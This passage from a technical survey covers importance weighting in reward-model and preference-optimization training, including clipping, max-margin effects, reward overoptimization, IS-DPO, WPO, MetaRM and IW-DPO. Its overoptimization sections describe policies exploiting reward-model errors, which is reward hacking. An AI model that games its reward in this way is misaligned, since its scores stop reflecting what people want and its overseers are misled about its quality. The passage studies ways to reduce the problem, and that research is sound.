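Self-normalization divides the weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. This makes the estimate less sensitive to how many heavily weighted examples the sample contains. In the example with exact weights, it reduces the standard error from 1.2 points to 1.1. The ratio of two noisy sums is slightly biased, but Agapiou and colleagues show that for any quantity between −1 and 1 the bias is at most $12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fb}}[w^2]/n$. It therefore disappears as data accumulate, unlike the bias from capping weights at a fixed value or raising them to a fixed power. In training, dividing by the total weight of the whole dataset doesn't change which model has the lowest weighted loss, so self-normalization matters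 only when done within small batches. Like KMM and KLIEP, it also hides errors that would show up in the average weight.

Some methods reduce the effect of noise without altering the weights. The doubly robust correction applies the weights only to an auxiliary model's errors, and these errors vary little if the model predicts well. Huang and colleagues scale the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the effective share, so that a batch dominated by a few responses changes the model less.

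Clipping, the simplest and most selective remedy, reduces every weight above a cap to the cap and leaves the rest unchanged. The largest weights belong to the examples most underrepresented in the feedback relative to deployment, so clipping limits the correction where it matters most. If the model is misspecified, a fixed cap also changes what the model converges to.

The evidence on whether clipping helps is mixed. Gogolashvili and colleagues proved that weighted kernel regression can converge faster with a well-chosen cap on the weights than with the exact weights. In an experiment by Cortes and colleagues, clipping had no effect until the cap was low enough to affect the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. They got faster convergence by sorting the examples by weight, dividing them into groups, and giving each example its group's average weight. This preserves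 the total weight of the most under-represented group and removes only the differences within it.

Cortes and colleagues knew the true weights, and they expect clipping to help more when large weights come from estimation error. A developer with estimated weights usually has to inspect an example to tell whether its large weight is an error or reflects a real gap in the feedback.

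## Do the weights still matter when a large network is trained?

When a reward model can't rank every training comparison correctly, as with the earlier length-only model, the importance weights determine which ones it gets wrong. A large network may be able to rank them all correctly, which leaves no errors to trade off against each other. The weights can still change the order in which the network learns the comparisons, but they may not change the final model.

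### Why weights fade on separable data

Take a reward model that multiplies each feature of a response by an adjustable parameter and adds up the results. For comparison $i$, let $d_i$ be the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's. The margin $m_i = \theta \cdot d_i$ is the preferred response's lead in reward. The data are separable if some $\theta$ makes every margin positive. Doubling that $\theta$ doubles every margin and lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, so the loss has no finite minimum and the parameters keep growing. At large margins the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight merely shifts the margin:

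$$w_i\, e^{-m_i} = e^{-(m_i - \log w_i)}$$

A weight of 256 is therefore equivalent to subtracting 5.5 from the margin, which is a large change when margins are around 5 but a negligible one when they are around 500.

As the margins grow, the comparisons with the smallest margins account for nearly all the remaining loss. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that gradient descent on a linear model converges to the max-margin direction, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for parameters of a given overall size. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) explains why weights don't affect this limit. A weight of 3 is the same as three copies of an example, and extra copies don't change the smallest margin.

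Suppose the feedback consists of one coding comparison with a weight of 3 and one chat comparison with a weight of 0.5. Each depends on its own feature, and the preferred response leads by one unit on that feature. With the loss $e^{-m}$ and parameters that start at zero, the coding parameter after training time $t$ is $\log(1+3t)$ and the chat parameter is $\log(1+0.5t)$. In a new comparison, response A leads by 1 on the coding feature and response B leads by 1.5 on the chat feature.

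| Training time | Coding parameter | Chat parameter | Ratio | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 | A |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 1.3 | B |
| 1,000,000 | 14.9 | 13.1 | 1.1 | B |

Without weights, the two parameters are always equal and B always wins. With weights, A wins until a training time of about 66. After that, B wins with or without weights.

The weights' effect can fade very slowly. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, bounded the distance between the direction after $t$ steps and the max-margin direction. The weights appear in the numerator of the bound, and the denominator grows only like $\log t$. Halving the bound therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million.

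### What happened in real networks

Byrd and Lipton were the first to study this effect systematically in deep networks. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, networks that gave dogs more weight labelled more test images as dogs. By the end, most weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test labels, compared with 78% for networks with the same weights but different random seeds. A majority vote over nine seeds raised the first figure by removing some random variation, but the weights evidently mattered little.

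The same pattern appeared in BERT, an early language model, trained to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. The training time matters more here than the eventual result, because developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, and the models with extreme weights took over 100 to settle. At the usual stopping point, the weights still had a large effect.

L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, restored part of the importance weights' effect because it keeps the parameters from growing so large that the weights become negligible. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not limit parameter size and did not restore the effect. But with L2, a weight's influence depends on the strength of the penalty, which the density ratio does not determine. A residual network also remained sensitive to the weights after 1,000 epochs,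 but only with batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal signals. Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain why.

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment, and the differences between models trained with different weights disappeared after about 230 epochs. L2 regularization helped when the classes were balanced but not when one was scarce, which is the case weights are meant to correct. Vo also tested covariate shift and found no benefit, but this is weak evidence because even the model trained without any shift was right only about half the time.

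### Discarding and repeating examples

Removing examples can change the max-margin solution, because the removed examples may include those with the smallest margins. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the networks labelled more test images as the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. They suggest discarding examples as an alternative to weighting when data are plentiful. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary training on a balanced subset was a strong baseline.

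The advantage can reverse when the data are not separable. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied networks in which only the last layer is retrained, often with fewer parameters than examples. Weights work there, but they have to be larger than the usual ratio. To give a rare class with share $\pi$ the same error rate as a common one, the rare class needs a weight of

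$$\rho = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and $\delta = 0.2$, the weight should be 7 instead of 4. Once $\delta$ reaches $2\pi$, here 0.4, no finite weight equalises the errors. In this setting weighting beats discarding, which would leave so few examples that $\delta$ would rise to 0.5. The formula comes from an idealised model with squared loss, and equal error rates are a different goal from matching deployment. But a developer who trains only the last layer of a reward model should not assume that the density ratio is the best weight.

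Repeating examples and weighting them lead training to the same limit by different paths. *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024) shows that the two are equivalent when every update uses the whole dataset but differ when updates use small random batches. If one kind of prompt makes up 1% of feedback and 60% of deployment, weighting produces rare updates that are 60 times the normal size, while repetition produces normal-sized updates 60 times as often. The average update is the same, but the mean squared update from these prompts is 60 times larger with weighting. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (2020) attributes the better results of resampling to training on small random batches. However, repetition shows the network each rare comparison 60 times in a single epoch, so the network may memorise it.

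### Weights that change during training

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that adjusting the weights during training also often fails to keep them effective. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) They considered any scheme that reweights examples from step to step, including most versions of distributionally robust optimisation.

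The proof is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Every update is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by some number, and the importance weights affect only those numbers. The total change in the parameters therefore lies in the space that the inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one change in that space fits every example exactly, so every weighting that drives the error to zero produces that same change.

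Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide networks with squared loss. For the logistic loss, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, they prove that linear models converge to the max-margin solution. Regularization matters only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. With squared loss, if the regularized network's training error stays below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unweighted training by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

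The convergence theorems require the weights to settle at positive values. Discarding an example gives it a weight of zero, so the theorems do not rule out the effect that Byrd and Lipton observed when they discarded examples. The theorems also assume training without early stopping. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but they cite benchmarks of realistic distribution shifts on which reweighting did not significantly improve on ordinary training, even with early stopping.

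### Losses that preserve the effect

Wang and colleagues attribute the weights' loss of influence to the exponential tail of the usual loss rather than the size of the network. They replace that tail with a polynomial one, such as $1/m$ for margin $m$. Since $w/m = 1/(m/w)$, a weight now divides the margin instead of subtracting from it, and its influence doesn't fade as margins grow.

In the example with one coding and one chat comparison, the ratio of the two parameters now settles at the cube root of the ratio of the weights, $\sqrt[3]{6} \approx 1.8$, so A keeps the higher reward however long training lasts. The cube root also explains why, in their theory, when one class had $\tau$ times as many examples as the other, the weight that worked was about $\tau^3$ rather than the correct importance weight $\tau$. With that weight, and under strong assumptions about the data, the error on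 a balanced test set goes to zero as the problem grows, while the max-margin classifier's error can stay at or above 1/8.

The loss with a polynomial tail raised test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy, the standard loss, in tests on images of cats and dogs at a ratio of 10:1 and on photographs of faces. Training continued after the networks reached 100% training accuracy. Early stopping also improved test accuracy with both losses, so part of the benefit is available without changing the loss. With human feedback, a polynomial tail has a further drawback because it breaks the Bradley-Terry link between rewards and preference probabilities, on which DPO relies.

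### Are preference data separable?

Reward models often have billions of parameters and are trained on at most a few million comparisons, so they can fit every comparison. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the max-margin argument to DPO, assuming a linear approximation of the policy and separable comparisons.

If one annotator prefers response A and another prefers response B on the same prompt, no reward model can give both judgements a positive margin, so the data are not separable. Xu and colleagues proved that for linear models, the weights help determine the solution on the non-separable part of the data. DPO can run into such conflicts in practice. In *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), margins for majority preferences rose during training, while those for minority preferences stayed negative and fell further.

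But under covariate shift, conflicting judgements on the same pair get the same weight. The weights therefore make no lasting difference to a network flexible enough to match the vote on every pair, as with the earlier model of length and prompt type. They matter in the long run if the network cannot match all the votes at once, or if judgements on the same pair get different weights.

Most datasets contain few pairs labelled both ways. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) report in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority use a single annotator or release only the majority's choice. A pair on which people split 70 to 30 then appears unanimous, and DPO's ideal margin for a unanimous pair is infinite. Disagreement becomes label noise spread over similar pairs, which a large network can memorise. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of their image labels,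 the effect of the weights still faded because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

This can happen quickly. In the 2023 report on the chat model *Zephyr*, accuracy on the training comparisons was perfect after one epoch of DPO, and the best model was trained for three. Chen and colleagues found that preference-tuned models, including Zephyr, rank fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. The two results are consistent because Chen and colleagues measured whether the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability, while DPO's margin measures how much training has raised that response's probability relative to the other's. The margin can therefore be positive even when the policy still ranks the pair wrongly.

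### One pass or many

Reward model training usually stops much earlier than training did in these experiments. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes one epoch as standard practice, although eight of its 18 best newly trained models were trained for two. In *Command A* (2025), the reward model's performance collapsed in a second epoch because it had memorised the data, so training used each comparison once per stage.

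In a single pass over the data, every comparison is new to the network. If the weights are correct, the average update is then the same as if the comparisons had come from deployment, although individual updates are noisier. This is no longer guaranteed on a second pass, because the network has already adapted to the labels.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analyses a simplified network in which unweighted training takes about $\sqrt{R}$ times as long to learn distinctions among rare classes as among common ones, where $R$ is the ratio of their frequencies. Suitable weights equalise the speeds, but training ends at the same solution with or without them. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also trained a small network on handwritten digits, with two digits ten times as common as the other two. Without weights, it told the common digits apart by step 40 and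 the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. A reward model trained for one epoch may be at a comparable stage with its rare prompts, in which case weighting could help considerably.

Recent work on fine-tuning language models is consistent with this, but there is little of it and the evidence is indirect. *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that removing the weights lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's coding scores at every dataset size tested. In *Filter-then-Weight* (2026), training on a selected and weighted 5% of the data often beat training on all of it. The exception was a case where the full dataset already resembled the target. Both studies concern supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Their methods also combine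 weighting with data selection, and selection can have a lasting effect of its own.

None of this shows how long density-ratio weights remain effective in a reward model. Longer training is a reason for caution, since *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports near-perfect memorisation after 16 epochs, as well as better results on reasoning tasks. A developer can measure the effect of the weights by training reward models with and without them, using several random seeds for each, and comparing the models' rankings on the target sample at the planned stopping point. If weighted and unweighted models disagree no more than models that differ only in their seed, the weights have no detectable effect.

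## Does weighting help when the model's own responses shift during training?

When the model's responses shift, a developer who has kept both the old and the new policy can compute the importance weight instead of estimating it. The calculation has to account for the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely tokens. Ackermann and colleagues, for instance, collected responses at a temperature of 1, trained the policy on responses at 0.7 and tested it at 0.01.

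### Overoptimization

Developers usually train the reward model once, on responses from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy, and at some point overoptimization sets in: the reward model's scores keep rising while quality as judged by people levels off or falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2022 using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used the gold model to train smaller reward models, then to score the policies trained on those smaller models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the resulting curves, in which the gap between the smaller model's score and the gold score measures overoptimization at each KL divergence from the starting model.

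Response shift is one cause of overoptimization, because the reward model has to score responses unlike those it learned from. A second cause is that training favors responses the reward model overrates. The ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 0.05$, a response whose reward is 0.2 points too high becomes about 55 times as likely as it should be, relative to correctly scored responses. Underrated responses do not balance this out, because the policy rarely produces them. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) traces overoptimization mainly to errors among high-reward responses. With these errors, a policy's win rate can look acceptable close to the starting model and collapse further away.

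Weighting can help if the reward model has used limited capacity to fit responses that the policy no longer writes. It cannot reveal that the reward model overrates a response if nobody compared similar responses.

Rewards can stay fairly accurate as the policy's responses shift. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge model's estimated probability that an answer is correct as the reward. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. However, the questions had an answer key, and correctness may be easier for a judge model to assess than human preferences.

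### Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling

Ackermann and colleagues' method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, reweights the original comparisons to match the current policy $\pi_i$ instead of the starting policy $\pi_1$. The prompts and the judgements are assumed not to change, so their probabilities cancel and leave a product of two response ratios:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

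If the current policy is three times as likely to write the preferred response and half as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison gets a weight of 1.5.

In theory, the reward model needs retraining after every policy update. That would be far too slow, so the method works in rounds:

1. Train the policy on 100,000 sampled responses with the current reward model.
2. Compute the weights for all the original comparisons and retrain the reward model with them.
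3. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, since the reward model should now be accurate near it.
4. Reset the value function, an auxiliary network that predicts rewards, and start the next round.

Ackermann and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the retrained reward model's expected loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_n + WC\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

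where $W$ is the largest possible weight, $C$ the largest possible loss, and $\mathfrak{R}_n$ the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available reward models can fit random noise. They had 278,496 comparisons. For $\delta = 0.05$, the second term alone then exceeds $C$ once $W$ passes about 194, and the bound says nothing. Two 50-token responses reach that weight if the new policy makes each token only 5.4% more likely.

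The rule that importance sampling needs roughly $e^{\text{KL}}$ examples gives a looser limit, but it is still only about 12.5 nats per comparison, or six per response. The policies in these experiments moved tens of nats from the starting model, so exact weights were impractical.

The results were still good. The table shows how often an eight-billion-parameter gold reward model scored the policy's response higher than the dataset's reference response. "Ordinary RLHF" means one reward model and a fixed KL reference.

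| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages results over more than one random seed; it uses three. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4% over three rounds. The method needed no new labels and took 19% longer than ordinary training.

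### How much of the gain comes from the weights?

The language-model experiments used heavily modified weights. Ackermann and colleagues first took a relative density ratio, then flattened it with an exponent of 0.001:

$$w = \left(\frac{\rho}{0.9 + 0.1\rho}\right)^{0.001}$$

The fraction cannot exceed 10, so no weight can exceed $10^{0.001} \approx 1.002$. A comparison whose two responses have together become $e^{100}$ times less likely still gets a weight of 0.90. The retrained reward model therefore learned from almost the same data mix as the original.

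The appendix's justification for the exponent is that it roughly gives the geometric mean of the token ratios for responses of 106 tokens. But the geometric mean would require an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009, which is nine times the exponent used. The two modifications are also redundant together, according to the appendix, and dropping the relative ratio changed the win rate only from 74.4% to 74.3%.

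Larger exponents did no better. Without the relative ratio, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, against 64.4% for ordinary RLHF. The weights differ substantially at 0.03, where the comparison that previously counted for 0.90 counts for 0.05. If the weights were responsible for the improvement, making them stronger would probably help. These were single runs, so noise could hide a small benefit. The comparison did not include an exponent of zero, which would have retrained the reward model with equal weights.

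A separate ablation, also with one seed, points to the KL reference:

| Training method (Pythia 1B, summaries) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 59.6% |
| Value function reset only | 60.0% |
| New KL reference, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Changing the reference produced 7.9 of the 9.0 points that the full method gained in two rounds. The remaining gain of 1.1 points is smaller than the main experiment's standard deviation between seeds, which was nearly three points.

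A new reference could help without a better reward model because it in effect weakens the penalty. If training converges, each round multiplies the policy's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so $m$ rounds with the same reward multiply them by $e^{mr/\beta}$, the same as a single round with a penalty of $\beta/m$. Ackermann and colleagues considered this and tried weaker penalties in ordinary RLHF. The gold scores improved but did not reach those of the full method. Real training stops before convergence, so several rounds may still produce a different policy than a single round with a weaker penalty.

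*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example of how a fixed reference can hold training back. The starting model is twice as likely to give a second-best response as the best one. Training raises the average reward by moving probability away from worthless responses, but at first the second-best response gains probability relative to the best one. Reaching a near-optimal policy and staying there requires a weak penalty for moving away from the reference. Updating the reference does not guarantee progress, however. In *ARMOR* (2026), training resumed from the best model so far, with that model as the new reference, and no penalty strength made training both stable and able to improve the model.

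The third round's extra three points could come from the weights or from moving the reference a second time. Retraining the reward model may also help regardless of the weights, because a new model trained on the same comparisons will probably make somewhat different mistakes. Some of the exploits the policy learned against the old model would then stop working. Retraining with equal weights over several seeds, with the reference moved on the same schedule, would show whether the weights caused the gain.

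Retraining the reward model every 100,000 samples worked better than every 10,000, 25,000 or 50,000, even though in theory it should be retrained as often as possible. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this may be because the value function is inaccurate for a while after each reset.

The clearest support for weighting comes from a toy problem with unflattened weights. Each "response" was a point in a square, the true reward had many peaks, and the reward model had only four hidden units, too few to fit them all. Under ordinary training the policy improved for a while and then got worse, but with weighting it came close to the optimum in three rounds. These conditions favor importance weighting because the reward model is badly misspecified, the space has only two dimensions, and the starting policy covers much of it. With responses of a hundred tokens, there is far less overlap between the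 starting policy and later ones.

### Weighting DPO by the same ratio

Direct alignment algorithms such as DPO also overoptimize. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace this to a weakness in how DPO keeps the policy near the starting model. A quadratic approximation of the DPO loss contains the term $\tfrac12(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)^2$, where $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the log ratios of the policy's probability to the starting model's for the preferred and rejected responses. When the responses come from the current policy, this term pushes the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty. When they come from the starting model, it does so only while the policy remains close to that model.

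Multiplying each comparison's loss by $\rho$ restores the match on average. In an example with four possible responses, the unweighted term's gradient diverged from the KL penalty's gradient as $\beta$ fell, and could point the opposite way. The weighted gradient stayed closely aligned with it. For language models, Nguyen and colleagues cap the weight to control its variance, although their printed formula takes a maximum instead. They call the method IS-DAAs, short for importance-sampling direct alignment algorithms, and its DPO version IS-DPO.

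They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts. With a weak drift penalty ($\beta = 0.01$), most other methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined, while IS-DPO kept improving or stayed level. The best cap was about 2.7. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 chose IS-DPO's responses over the dataset's preferred ones in 74.0% of cases, compared with 71.1% for DPO, averaged over three seeds. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, IS-DPO scored 6.3%, compared with 5.8% for DPO and 6.9% for $\chi$PO, a method with a stronger drift penalty.

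Unlike the flattened weights, these are large enough to matter, but they probably don't work by estimating the loss on the current policy's responses. Correct weights average one over the starting model's responses, but Nguyen and colleagues observed that the average ratio shrank during training. The policy had moved most of its probability to responses outside the dataset, which weighting can't account for. At $\beta = 0.01$, IS-DPO settled at a KL divergence of about 30 nats, well beyond what weighting any preference dataset could correct.

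The weights instead slow learning as the policy's probabilities for the training responses fall. If the policy now gives both responses in a comparison half their original probability, the comparison counts for a quarter as much. If it gives them a tenth, the comparison counts for a hundredth, and learning from it nearly stops. Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping, with the advantage that the developer needs no validation set to choose the stopping point. To test whether the weights do more than slow learning, one could run ordinary DPO with a learning rate that shrinks at the same rate as the average weight.

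### When the old policy is unknown

Many public datasets contain responses from several models whose probabilities are not available, so nobody can compute $\rho$ for them. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduces weighted preference optimization, which weights the DPO loss by the current policy's probabilities alone. It takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each response and multiplies the two means to get the pair's weight.

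Ackermann and colleagues object that WPO's weighting corrects response shift only if the old policy was uniform. Suppose the old policy generated response A three times as often as response B, and the new policy generates both equally often. Correct weights would give each copy of A a third of the weight of each copy of B, so that the two responses have equal total influence. WPO gives every copy the same weight, so A still has three times the influence of B.

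The simplest version also gives more weight to prompts on which the model is confident, because all its responses there have higher probabilities. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide each token's probability by the value expected for a token sampled from the policy. On AlpacaEval 2, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with DPO had a length-corrected win rate of 20.6% against GPT-4 Turbo. The simple weights raised this to 22.0%, and the adjusted weights raised it to 24.4%. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the adjusted weights raised the win rate from 28.2% to 33.8%. The DPO and adjusted-weight results are averages over five seeds.

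These gains probably do not come from correcting the shift. Weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as the full method, while weighting by the preferred response alone was usually worse than DPO. A plausible explanation is that DPO needlessly suppresses responses the policy would hardly ever write, and the weights reduce this. The benefit also varies between settings. WPO beat DPO in three of Ackermann and colleagues' six comparisons and lost in the other three.

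New responses helped much more than weights. When Zhou and colleagues trained on fresh responses from the starting model and GPT-4 Turbo, with new labels from GPT-4 Turbo, ordinary DPO reached 37.9% for Mistral and 44.2% for Llama. Some of this gain came from better data from a stronger model, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of matching the policy. Adding the weights raised the scores by a further 4.1 points for Mistral and 1.6 for Llama, but lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 75.1% to 66.7%.

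### Adapting the reward model without ratios

*MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that uses responses from the current policy but needs neither their probabilities nor new labels. Before each update, the algorithm temporarily changes the reward model's parameters to spread out its scores for different responses to the same prompt. It then computes the usual loss on the original comparisons with these temporary parameters and applies the resulting gradient to the real parameters. To a first approximation, this gives more influence to comparisons that also help the reward model distinguish the current policy's responses.

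Dou and colleagues propose the method because scores for new responses bunch together as training proceeds. They interpret this as the reward model losing its ability to tell responses apart, although the policy's responses may simply be getting more alike. The larger problem is that the spread of scores doesn't depend on whether the ranking is correct, so a reward model that ranked every new response backwards would have the same spread as a correct one. Only the old comparisons train the reward model to rank correctly, and the method exists because they are a poor guide to the new responses.

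In experiments with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's in 51% of cases after one round, 78% after four and 72% after five. Dialogue results peaked in the third round. Each figure is based on 100 prompts, so the late declines could be noise, but the early gains are too large to be noise. As with Ackermann and colleagues' method, it is unclear how much the adaptation contributed. Dou and colleagues compared MetaRM's best round with ordinary RLHF. They did not include a control that retrained an ordinary reward model for the same number of rounds.

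Newer methods go further. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model the policy's internal signals as they change. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the reward model's own scores to help sort the policy's new responses into positive and negative examples for further training. This could reinforce a mistake if the reward model already overrates a response. Ackermann and colleagues tested an older method that creates labels automatically by grouping the policy's responses by meaning and treating the largest group as preferred. Its average win rate on summaries with Pythia 1B was 57.1%, below the 62.9% of ordinary RLHF, and it varied widely between seeds.

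### Why the response ratio leaves the prompt mix unchanged

Even an exact response ratio contains no information about what users will ask. For any prompt $x$, the average ratio over the old policy's responses is

$$\sum_y \pi_1(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_i(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} = \sum_y \pi_i(y \mid x) = 1$$

The weights shift influence between responses to the same prompt but leave each prompt's total influence unchanged. If 80% of the feedback is about chat and 20% about coding, the weighted feedback has the same proportions, regardless of what the policy has learned or what people will ask after release.

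*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the reward model's average error in deployment, with separate factors for the shift in prompts and the shift in the model's responses. The bound is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the feedback distribution, multiplied by a coverage coefficient that is at most $C_{\text{prompt}} \times C_{\text{policy}}$. Each factor is the root-mean-square density ratio for its part of the shift, and the policy factor uses the worst prompt. If prompts are 80% chat and 20% coding in the feedback data but 40% chat and 60% coding in deployment, the prompt factor is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.5^2 + 0.2 \times 3^2} \approx 1.4$. This makes the bound about 40% higher even if the policy never changes, because keeping the policy close to its starting point reduces only the policy factor.

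Capped or shrinking weights can unintentionally change the prompt mix, because they no longer average one for every prompt. Suppose the policy has changed most on coding, and the average weight has fallen to 0.5 for chat comparisons and 0.1 for coding ones. Coding's share of the training signal then drops from 20% to about 5%, although it will make up 60% of deployment. A developer can prevent this drop by rescaling the response weights so that they average one within each type of prompt. Raising coding's share to 60% requires a separate prompt weight, which must be based on evidence about users.

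## Does weighting toward a sample of deployment data help?

A target sample can provide evidence about users, and two groups have tested using one to weight preference data. Lodkaew and colleagues used the sample to estimate importance weights for DPO. Driss, Frick and colleagues searched directly for the weights that made a reward model perform best on the sample, without estimating an importance ratio. Both methods improved on unweighted training, but both were tested on data from the same source as the target sample.

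### Importance-weighted DPO

The method in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models under Deployment Distribution Shift*, called IW-DPO, adapts dynamic importance weighting, with which Fang and colleagues re-estimate the weights as a network trains. It needs a large set of training comparisons and a much smaller target sample, both with judgements. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy on some training comparisons and some target comparisons, and record the probability it gives each response.
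2. Reduce each comparison to one or two numbers. The version called IW-DPO-L uses the DPO loss. IW-DPO-R uses the implied rewards of the two responses, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each.
3. Estimate the density ratio between the target numbers and the training numbers.
4. Multiply each training comparison's DPO loss by its estimated weight, and update the policy.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' implied rewards. Suppose one pair of responses has implied rewards of 2 and 1, and another has −4 and −5, with the preferred response first. The difference is 1 in both, so both have a loss of 0.31 and IW-DPO-L must give them the same weight. But the policy has made both responses in the first pair more likely than under the starting model, and both in the second much less likely. IW-DPO-R can use this information, and Lodkaew and colleagues found that its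 weights differed more clearly between comparisons than those of IW-DPO-L.

The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference model. When it does, every implied reward is zero and every loss is $\log 2$, so neither version can initially distinguish relevant comparisons from irrelevant ones. The first update is therefore ordinary DPO on the whole mix, and the weights become useful only after the policy has learned from both kinds of comparison.

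Lodkaew and colleagues simulated three shifts:

| Goal | Training comparisons | Test comparisons | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Helpful but harmful responses, plus helpful and harmless ones | Helpful and harmless responses only | Responses |
| Science | Prompts about science fiction, plus prompts about science | Science only | Prompts |
| Culture | American judgements, plus Indian ones | Indian judgements only | Judgements |

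Overall, IW-DPO improved the win rate by about 4% over standard DPO. The improvement was larger for harmlessness and science than for culture, and performance fell as the shift became more severe. The choice of density-ratio estimator made no significant difference.

In all three experiments, the training data already included relevant comparisons, and the method had to pick them out. If a share $s$ of the training comparisons is relevant, the correct weight is $1/s$ for those and zero for the rest, so the effective sample size is $s$ times the number collected. If 5% of 20,000 comparisons are relevant, the effective sample size is 1,000. This reduction probably accounts for some of the decline under severe shift. A developer whose target sample also contains 1,000 comparisons could get about as much information by training on it directly, which suggests that the method is not worth using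 in that case.

The result for culture may be weaker because American and Indian annotators presumably agree about many pairs, and on those pairs it hardly matters whose judgement gets more weight.

### Learning weights by differentiating through training

A density ratio measures how common an example will be, which is only indirectly related to how useful it is for training. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) measure usefulness directly in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. Let $\theta(w)$ be the parameters from training with weights $w$, and let $L'$ be the average loss on the target sample. They look for non-negative weights that minimize $L'(\theta(w))$, using its derivative with respect to each weight, which they call the metagradient.

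For a single training step with learning rate $\eta$, the metagradient is easy to work out. The step changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\sum_i w_i \nabla\ell(z_i;\theta)$, so

$$\frac{\partial L'(\theta')}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\;\nabla L'(\theta')\cdot\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

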